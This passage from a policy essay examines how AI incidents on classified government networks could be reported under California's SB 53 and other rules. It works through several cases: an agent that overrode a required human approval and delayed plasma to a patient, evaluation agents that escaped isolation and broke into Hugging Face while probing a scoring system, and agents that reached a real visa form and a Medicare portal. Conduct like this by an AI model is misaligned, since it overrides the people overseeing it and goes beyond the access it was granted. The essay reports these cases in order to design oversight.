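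The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has two frameworks. It describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its compliance document for SB 53, and the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a court accepts that division, California cannot treat the voluntary policy's promise to disclose each redaction in a risk report as an enforceable part of the framework. The attorney general could reply that the act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the voluntary policy fits this definition too.

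A company may also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could remove a promise to publish failures before agreeing to a classified contract that would make the promise hard to keep, though anyone who compared the versions could see the timing.

SB 53 may require some disclosure about government models before any incident occurs. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, intended uses and general restrictions, and a large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, with no exception for government customers. However, the contract-conflict clause would excuse the developer to the extent that publishing the report strictly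 conflicted with its contract with a federal body. A lightly retrained model like Claude Gov may not count as "substantially" modified, and the developer's own framework sets that test. A government model with major new abilities would be more likely to need its own report.

#### What the company may redact

A developer may redact documents it publishes under these rules when necessary to protect national security, public safety, trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the redaction and its justification "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years.

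The description can therefore be very short, such as "We have withheld one evaluation under federal secrecy law." Even that sentence reveals that a secret evaluation exists, and if its existence is classified, the developer can leave the sentence out. Readers may then not know that anything is missing.

The five-year rule is meant to preserve what the company removed, but it works poorly for classified material. The developer may never have had the log, and the rule does not require it to get records from the agency. If it did have classified records, the industrial security rule normally lets a contractor keep them for only two years after a contract ends, unless the agency agrees to a longer period. If the agency wanted the records back, federal law would override the five-year rule. Even if the developer kept them, the attorney general's staff might not be cleared to read them.

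### When "no serious incidents" would mislead

Suppose that in January the developer publishes a safety report with the sentence "Our models had no serious incidents last year." By then its cleared engineer has learned that a patient died because the model delayed the plasma. Has the company broken the law?

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

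Whether the sentence is true depends partly on what the company means by "serious incident". If the report defines the term as a critical safety incident, the sentence may be true, because it is unclear whether the plasma failure was a loss of control. Without a definition, most readers would assume that the term includes a death to which a model contributed, and the sentence would be false in that ordinary sense.

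A false sentence violates the act only if it also concerns catastrophic risk or the framework. The developer would point out that one death is far below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, and would invoke the exclusion for federal activity. The attorney general would answer that the model had overridden its user's instructions, and that a commercial copy with the same fault might do this on a much larger scale. I expect the attorney general's argument would be stronger if the company had used the sentence as evidence that its controls work. For example, "We had no serious incidents, which shows that our models respect human approval" would mislead readers about the fault the company knew of.

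The good-faith defence depends on what people at the company knew. Those who wrote the claim about all its deployments may have no clearance and may sincerely believe it. But if the company cannot see most of what happens on a classified network, it has no reasonable basis for the claim, even if nobody there has heard of a failure. An unqualified claim would be especially hard for Anthropic to defend because it has acknowledged that its visibility is limited.

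Secrecy law is a poor excuse for a false assurance about classified deployments. It forbids the developer to reveal the incident, but the developer can comply by saying nothing about those deployments. Permission to redact is not an excuse either, since it allows a company to remove information but not to replace it with a false assurance.

The company could accurately write: "We identified no critical safety incidents, as California law defines them, in our commercial services last year. This statement does not cover classified government networks, where we have limited access to records." The company can check the claim in the first sentence, and the second sentence makes its scope clear. If the agency objects to any mention of classified networks, the company can publish only the first sentence, which is already limited to commercial services, although fewer readers will notice that classified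 networks are left out.

If the exclusion first appears in the year of the plasma failure, a careful reader may guess why. The developer should therefore include it in every report, starting before its first classified deployment if possible. Intelligence agencies do the same when they neither confirm nor deny that records exist, because that answer protects a secret only if they also give it when there is nothing to hide.

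California would struggle to discover a misleading statement about a classified incident. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. Kodama and Chen note that other California employees are protected when they report a breach of the law. But an engineer reporting to the attorney general would have to leave out the classified facts, and the cleared federal officials who could receive them have no power to enforce SB 53.

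### How the Hugging Face attack became public

The attack on Hugging Face shows how disclosure can work when no classification rules apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

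Fortune reported that on 26 August OpenAI published that report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

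The table compares what happened with what would probably have happened if the agents had been running on a classified network and had broken into another classified system.

| Step | Hugging Face | Classified equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The victim discloses the attack | Three days after it ended | The agency can tell its own security officials but would probably not tell the public |
| The developer recognises its agents | A week after the attack ended | Only if the agency shares the evidence or the developer's cleared staff see it |
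| Someone stops the agents | OpenAI moved to contain them once it made the connection | The agency could act without waiting for the developer |
| Outsiders investigate | METR and Redwood Research examined the incident | Investigators would need clearances, a need to know and the agency's consent |
| Investigators publish | Just over six weeks after the attack ended | Only after the agency had reviewed the text, perhaps with most of the evidence removed |

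Classification would harm the outside investigation most, because METR's explanation of the agents' behaviour depended on evidence about what they had written and done. If a sanitised report contained only the statement "agents accessed a system without permission", other developers could not judge whether their own agents might organise themselves in the same way.

OpenAI took a week to recognise its agents, and classification did not cause the delay, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation. A developer that can miss such an attack on systems it controls should not assume it would quickly notice one on a system it cannot see. The later delay before publication is easier to defend, since investigators needed time to work through tens of thousands of messages, but a developer can issue a short warning before it has a full explanation.

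Anthropic also disclosed attacks after a delay. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In August, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, published a letter demanding answers. In a follow-up letter, Casar asked about disclosure to government bodies, affected parties and the public, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones among the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. He could ask these specific questions in public because Anthropic had already disclosed the incidents. For a classified failure, he would first have to learn of it, and might then have to ask in a closed briefing.

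Notice was also late after an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was not a classified deployment, so American classification rules do not explain the delay. A health portal's operators need to know quickly so they can close the route the agent used and check whether it saw patients' records. A first notice could give the time of the access and the account or address involved, and a later one could cover the agent's reasons.

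If the agent had been working for a US agency on a classified network, OpenAI would have needed that agency's permission to give Australian officials classified details. The agency itself could have warned cleared officials in Australia, since the two governments routinely share intelligence. But the portal's staff would probably have needed an unclassified version, which would have had to be written and approved before they could start checking the records.

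## Proposed ways to report without revealing secrets

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government began building a federal channel for AI incident reports in October 2026. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified the designation of Anthropic, in charge of designing the process.

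The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits or human oversight its operator had set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The model's change fits this definition closely in both the plasma case and the near miss. But the plasma agent was already in use, not in training or evaluation. The definition also excludes the false report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot was answering the analyst's question. It excludes the forbidden use as well, because an officer told the model what to do.

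It is not yet clear whether Michael's process will cover classified deployments. Several other designs could, though some of them exist only as ideas.

| Design | Sender | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security case | Developer | Federal agency with powers to investigate | Any event that weakens a safety claim the developer made before release |
| Cleared federal recipient | Developer, integrator or user | Federal testing office or inspector general | Full classified account |
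| Paired reports | Agency and developer | Cleared office for one version, outsiders for the other | Classified account, and an unclassified description of the flaw |
| Equivalence | Developer | Federal authority in place of a state office | Whatever the federal rule requires |
| Cleared state officials | Agency, or developer with its permission | A few officials in each state | Classified account |
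| Delayed or aggregated publication | Government office that holds the reports | Public | An account after a set date or event, or yearly totals |
| Notice to the developer | Agency, perhaps through the integrator | Developer's cleared staff | The fault, the model version and the relevant records |

### Reporting whatever weakens a safety claim

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. In this document, they would argue that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security and cite test results for each claim. After release, they would have 24 hours to report "any event which weakens a claim". A federal agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and its records, and require all relevant developers to improve their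 safeguards.

Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then finds someone using the model to get coaching for an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event even if the attack fails. Ortega borrows this approach from industries such as nuclear power. In 2024 the operator of a Connecticut reactor had to report that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming.

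If the developer in the plasma case had claimed that its model respects limits set by users, the unauthorised change would weaken that claim whether or not the patient died. The near miss would therefore be reportable, though it isn't under the state laws. The forbidden use would be reportable only if the developer had claimed that its safeguards block such requests. The ship error probably wouldn't be, since Ortega is mainly concerned with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

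His proposal covers publicly deployed systems and does not discuss classified customers. It would not cover a version trained separately for the government. If the military runs the commercial model, however, a failure on a Secret network is also evidence about the model the public uses, and it weakens the developer's claim regardless of where it happened. The developer might be able to report the flaw using its test with the invented grocery distributor, without including the log.

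Developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But many trivial events could slightly weaken a broad claim, and he leaves open how much evidence should trigger a report and how actively developers should look for incidents. The second omission is serious for a classified deployment, because a developer that cannot see the logs will rarely discover anything to report.

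### A cleared office that does not run the deployment

A federal recipient with cleared staff could read the plasma log directly. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could check whether the commercial version has the same fault. An inspector general could obtain the medical command's records and connect the late flight with the death. Neither office could easily do the other's job, so it would make sense to send the report to the inspector general, who could bring in Commerce's testers.

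This arrangement would cover the near miss if the engineer reported the broken approval rule, and the forbidden use if someone thought the officer had exceeded what was allowed. To include the Commerce office, it would need a standing authorisation in the contract or from the agency, because a contractor may not pass one agency's classified information to another on its own initiative.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the department could also ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident on a logistics network that killed one person would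 fall far below that threshold, but it might still be reportable, depending on how the bill defines a major safety incident.

The Super Intelligence Force could also receive reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so its staff could presumably obtain the necessary clearances. But Clayton oversees intelligence agencies and Michael's department runs the military networks, so both men would receive reports about failures in programmes they are responsible for.

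Commerce would have less reason than the defence department to protect a military programme, but its secretary answers to the same president as the secretary of defence. That is a fair objection to relying on any executive office alone. A rule could also require Commerce to send each report to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, whose members do not work for the president.

### Two versions of the same report

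The agency and the developer could write a full classified account and, at the same time, an unclassified one that describes only the flaw. For the plasma case, the unclassified account might read: "An agent with permission to correct routine records changed a record that required human approval. It did so after finding two bookings for the same space. The developer has reproduced the behaviour with invented data."

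A hospital or a rival developer could use that warning. The near miss would produce the same text, so readers could not tell whether anyone had died. The ship error would also produce a useful warning, which is that an analyst's second use of AI can make a chatbot's answer look like a finished intelligence report. The forbidden use would produce very little warning, because the model had no flaw to describe.

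The two versions should be written together, while the people who know which details are sensitive are still working on the case. The contract could give the agency ten days to object to the unclassified text, and require any objection to identify the specific sentence and the damage it would do. If the agency missed the deadline, its silence would count as approval under the procurement clause. Silence could not declassify anything, so an official would first have to confirm that the text was unclassified.

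A report may need context to be useful, even when that context can help an enemy. A warning that names no customer may still reveal a secret if it comes from a company known to supply the Pentagon. The Commerce office could reduce that risk by publishing flaws from classified systems, commercial products and its own tests in one series, without saying where each one came from. It could also attach the invented test, which engineers could run on their own models and would learn more from than a log with most of its lines removed. This works for a simple fault like the broken approval rule, but would work less well for something like the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents and would be hard to recreate.

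### Federal reports that a state accepts

All three state laws allow a developer to meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the rule's reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California. A developer that chooses this route declares so to the state, and then violates state law if it fails to follow the federal rule. Because a state can designate a guidance document, voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that opted into it.

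| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a qualifying rule? | No | No | Yes |
| Extra condition for the federal rule | None | None | It must require independent audits |
| Copies of federal reports | Not required | Required at the same time as the federal report | Not required |

No federal rule clearly qualifies yet. The October practices are voluntary and concern training and evaluation. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but these are different from incidents. The audit condition in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* would exclude a rule that dealt only with reporting.

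If a federal rule qualified and allowed classified reports, a developer could send the plasma log to a cleared federal office and would not have to report to California as well. It would no longer have to choose between meeting the state deadline and obeying federal secrecy law. The near miss would be covered only if the federal rule covered more than the state's does.

This solution conflicts with New York's requirement to send copies. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer using the federal route must send the state office a copy of each critical safety incident report "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities", but it cannot lawfully send a classified one. A developer that withheld the copy would probably still satisfy the 72-hour rule, but it would break the separate duty to send copies unless federal secrecy law excused it. The office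 might accept a redacted version, though the statute does not mention one. It would be cleaner if the federal rule itself required an unclassified report as well as a classified one, since the developer could at least send New York the unclassified one.

States have good reason to be wary of equivalence. California's yearly totals include only incidents that its own office has reviewed, so they would omit any incident reported only to the federal government. But California learns nothing now when secrecy law blocks a report, and under equivalence a cleared official would at least read it. California and New York could also refuse to designate any federal rule that did not guarantee them an unclassified notice. Illinois has less leverage because it must designate a rule that meets its conditions.

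### Clearances for a few state officials

The federal government already has a programme for sharing classified information with states. President Obama created it in 2010 with Executive Order 13549, and the Department of Homeland Security manages it. State officials can get clearances, usually at the Secret level. A governor who signs a nondisclosure agreement can receive classified information without a background investigation. Many states also have fusion centres, where state and federal staff share information about threats, and some of these have rooms approved for classified material.

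California is the best placed of the three states, because the office that receives its AI incident reports also helps run its main fusion centre. New York's AI office belongs to a financial regulator, whose staff have had much less need for security clearances.

In the plasma case, the agency could show the log to two or three California officials with security clearances, who could judge whether the failure was a loss of control. But they could not enter the incident in the state's database, discuss it with an uncleared lawyer in the attorney general's office, or warn a hospital. It is unclear what the state would gain from their knowing about the danger.

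If a developer filed no report and cited federal secrecy law as the reason, a cleared official could check whether the information was really secret and whether the developer could have written an unclassified notice. But the agency could still refuse to show her the log. She would have little to check in the near-miss and forbidden-use cases, because state law requires no report of either.

### Publishing later, or only in totals

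Officials who classify information must already set a date or event for its declassification. For a model flaw, the event could be the day the military installs a fix. The public would then learn of the broken approval rule weeks or months after the plasma failure, when the knowledge would be much less useful to an enemy.

In the meantime a hospital would keep using a faulty model. The developer could reduce the danger by sending civilian customers the fix before anyone described the flaw, as software companies often do with security updates. The rule would also need a deadline for publication, since an agency could otherwise delay it indefinitely by never installing the fix.

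Yearly totals reveal less than reports on individual incidents, but a small total can still identify an incident. If a federal report listed one death involving an agent on a classified network, a reader could compare it with that year's casualty announcements. Adding civilian incidents to the total would hide the military one, but also any trend in military failures. A total of military incidents over several years would show some of that trend, but later.

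A total is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used the models. Ten failures would be alarming in ten thousand tasks but might not be in ten million. Counts could include near misses and perhaps forbidden uses, if the office collected such cases. They would help Congress notice an agency that runs thousands of agents and reports no failures. But a hospital could not tell from a total which fault to look for.

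### Requiring the agency to tell the developer

A contract could require the agency to notify a named, cleared employee of the developer within 72 hours of learning of a serious model fault. The notice would identify the model version, the limit the model broke and any known harm. The contract could also require the agency and the integrator to preserve the inputs, the logs and a copy of the model so that the developer could reproduce the failure. Military units already use a standard form, the Product Quality Deficiency Report, to report defective equipment so that the supplier can investigate.

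A contract clause requiring agencies to notify the developer of faults would have helped most with the Chinese ship, because officials had worked out that a chatbot misidentified the cargo. If the chatbot ran on a licensed model, the developer could have learned of the error within days. In the plasma case and the near miss, the clause would have had no effect until someone discovered that a model had moved the shipment. In the case of the forbidden use, the agency might deny that there was a fault, so the contract would also have to require notice of certain uses. The Pentagon would be much less likely to accept that requirement.

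A notice clause would give the developer no power to stop an operation, because it only requires faults to be reported afterwards. It would also benefit the agency, which cannot retrain the model itself. Michael has already objected to what he saw as Anthropic's attempt to gain "an approval role" in operations, and he could still see the clause as a step towards that.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness, because a developer might not know that the agency had withheld a notice, and few companies want to sue the Pentagon. S. 5601, the Senate bill on large AI contractors, would make those companies recertify their security information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA. A contract could require the agency to confirm just as often that it had passed on every known fault. This would help a little, because an official would have to sign a false statement to hide a fault, rather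 than just not send a notice.

### What air crash investigations protect and release

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause in order to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses that their statements will be confidential, and commanders may not use those confidential statements or the board's conclusions to discipline anyone. A separate accident board gathers evidence for the families, the public and possible lawsuits. The safety board gives it the flight data and other facts but not the confidential statements, so the accident board has to interview witnesses itself. The Air Force usually publishes the accident board's report.

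The courts have supported this separation. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release the confidential statements to companies that a pilot was suing over his ejection equipment. Federal law also prevents parties to a lawsuit from using the accident investigators' opinion about the cause as evidence.

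The military can publish frank reports about accidents involving sensitive aircraft. In November 2023 an Air Force Special Operations Command Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. About eight months later the Air Force published a report in which it identified a gearbox failure and criticised the crew's decision to keep flying. It also found that the Osprey programme had not adequately told the military services about earlier assessments of the gearbox's risks, so important safety information did not properly reach the people flying the aircraft. The opposite problem arises when an AI model's users know about a fault and its developer never hears of it.

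It is hard to measure how many accidents the confidentiality rules have prevented. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety counted 198 deaths and 157 lost aircraft in mishaps between fiscal 2013 and 2018, but nobody knows what the toll would have been if witnesses had said less.

In an AI version of this system, the model's log and the results of rerunning it would count as facts. The system would protect what the supply officer and the engineer said, so the officer could admit she hadn't checked her assumption that a colleague had moved the plasma. Air Force rules also let a manufacturer's experts assist a safety board under a promise of confidentiality, so the developer could take part. The system would cover the near miss only if its rules treated an unauthorised change as a mishap even when no one was injured.

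Confidentiality does not solve the problem of classification. Many facts about a crash are unclassified from the start, and wreckage on a beach is hard to hide. But in the plasma case, almost every fact begins on a Secret network, so an accident board might have nothing to publish until an official reviewed its report.

### What the government discloses about nuclear weapon accidents

The US government normally refuses to confirm or deny that nuclear weapons are at a particular place. But if an accident may endanger the public, Pentagon guidance requires officials to confirm to local authorities that a weapon is present. Officials may also confirm it after an accident to prevent widespread alarm. The guidance includes announcements written in advance, so the people at the scene only have to fill in the details. The military uses code words such as "Broken Arrow" to alert national commanders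 quickly to the most serious accidents.

Past disclosure has been worse than these rules suggest. In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, after a worker dropped a tool that pierced a fuel tank. One airman died, and the blast threw the nuclear warhead out of the silo. The Air Force at first refused to confirm publicly that there was a warhead, even though residents had left their homes and state officials were dealing with the emergency.

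The government later published a list of 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. One entry describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. It notes that there was no explosion, but not how close one bomb came to exploding. In 2013 the journalist Eric Schlosser published a 1969 document in which a weapons safety engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public had known about the accident for decades without knowing its most important safety lesson. A delayed or aggregated AI report could fail in the same way if it recorded the plasma death but not the broken approval rule.

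Writing announcements in advance would also work well for AI incidents. Before a deployment, the agency and the developer could agree on a few sentences about common faults, such as "a model acted without a required approval", and have an official clear them for release. If one of those faults occurred, an engineer could send the matching sentence to colleagues without security clearances, without waiting for a review.

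The public danger exception is harder to copy for AI incidents. Officials can see which homes are near a missile silo, but an agency whose model fails may not know which hospitals use the same model. The developer knows its customers but may not know about the failure.

### Secrecy and candour against outside scrutiny

The case for keeping reports secret is strong while an enemy could still exploit a flaw in a model on a military network. Replacing the model can take months, and even a brief warning about the flaw could help the enemy until then.

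Outside reporting may also make people less frank. As Hoefer points out, a candid report explains what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. In October the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its AI cases and be its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov. The task force mainly targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, but it will also advise on how to assess companies' compliance programmes. A developer could reasonably worry that a report to the Super Intelligence Force would reach prosecutors.

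Disclosure can also bring criticism that silence would have avoided. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

Supporters of outside reporting answer that the public may be using the same model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing authorities could address some of the risks that incident reports uncover, without needing new powers over AI. For example, a health regulator could ask hospitals to check their software, but only if it had heard about the fault. The agency where the incident occurred has an interest in describing its own failure as a minor error or a secret. The Pentagon would not discuss the false report about the Chinese ship.

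These arguments mostly concern different information. A hospital needs to know about the flaw but doesn't need the clinic's location or the flight times. Encouraging candour is a good reason to limit how prosecutors and plaintiffs use a witness's statement, as the Air Force does, but a poor reason to withhold a log from a cleared investigator. Once the military has installed a fix, the security case for hiding a general flaw is weak, especially if the developer can reproduce the flaw with invented data.

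Reporting is hard when a flaw endangers hospitals while the military still depends on the faulty model. A public warning could protect patients but expose soldiers. The agency should not decide alone whether to publish it, because the agency bears the military risk but not the civilian one.

The government already makes a similar choice about ordinary software through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several departments, including Defense and Commerce, decide whether to tell a vendor about a security flaw the government has found or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. The 2017 charter states that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. A similar board for AI could let the developer repair its civilian models at once and delay the public warning until the military had repaired its own. But the board could rule only on faults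 that an agency or a developer had brought to it, and in the plasma case neither has yet connected the model with the death.
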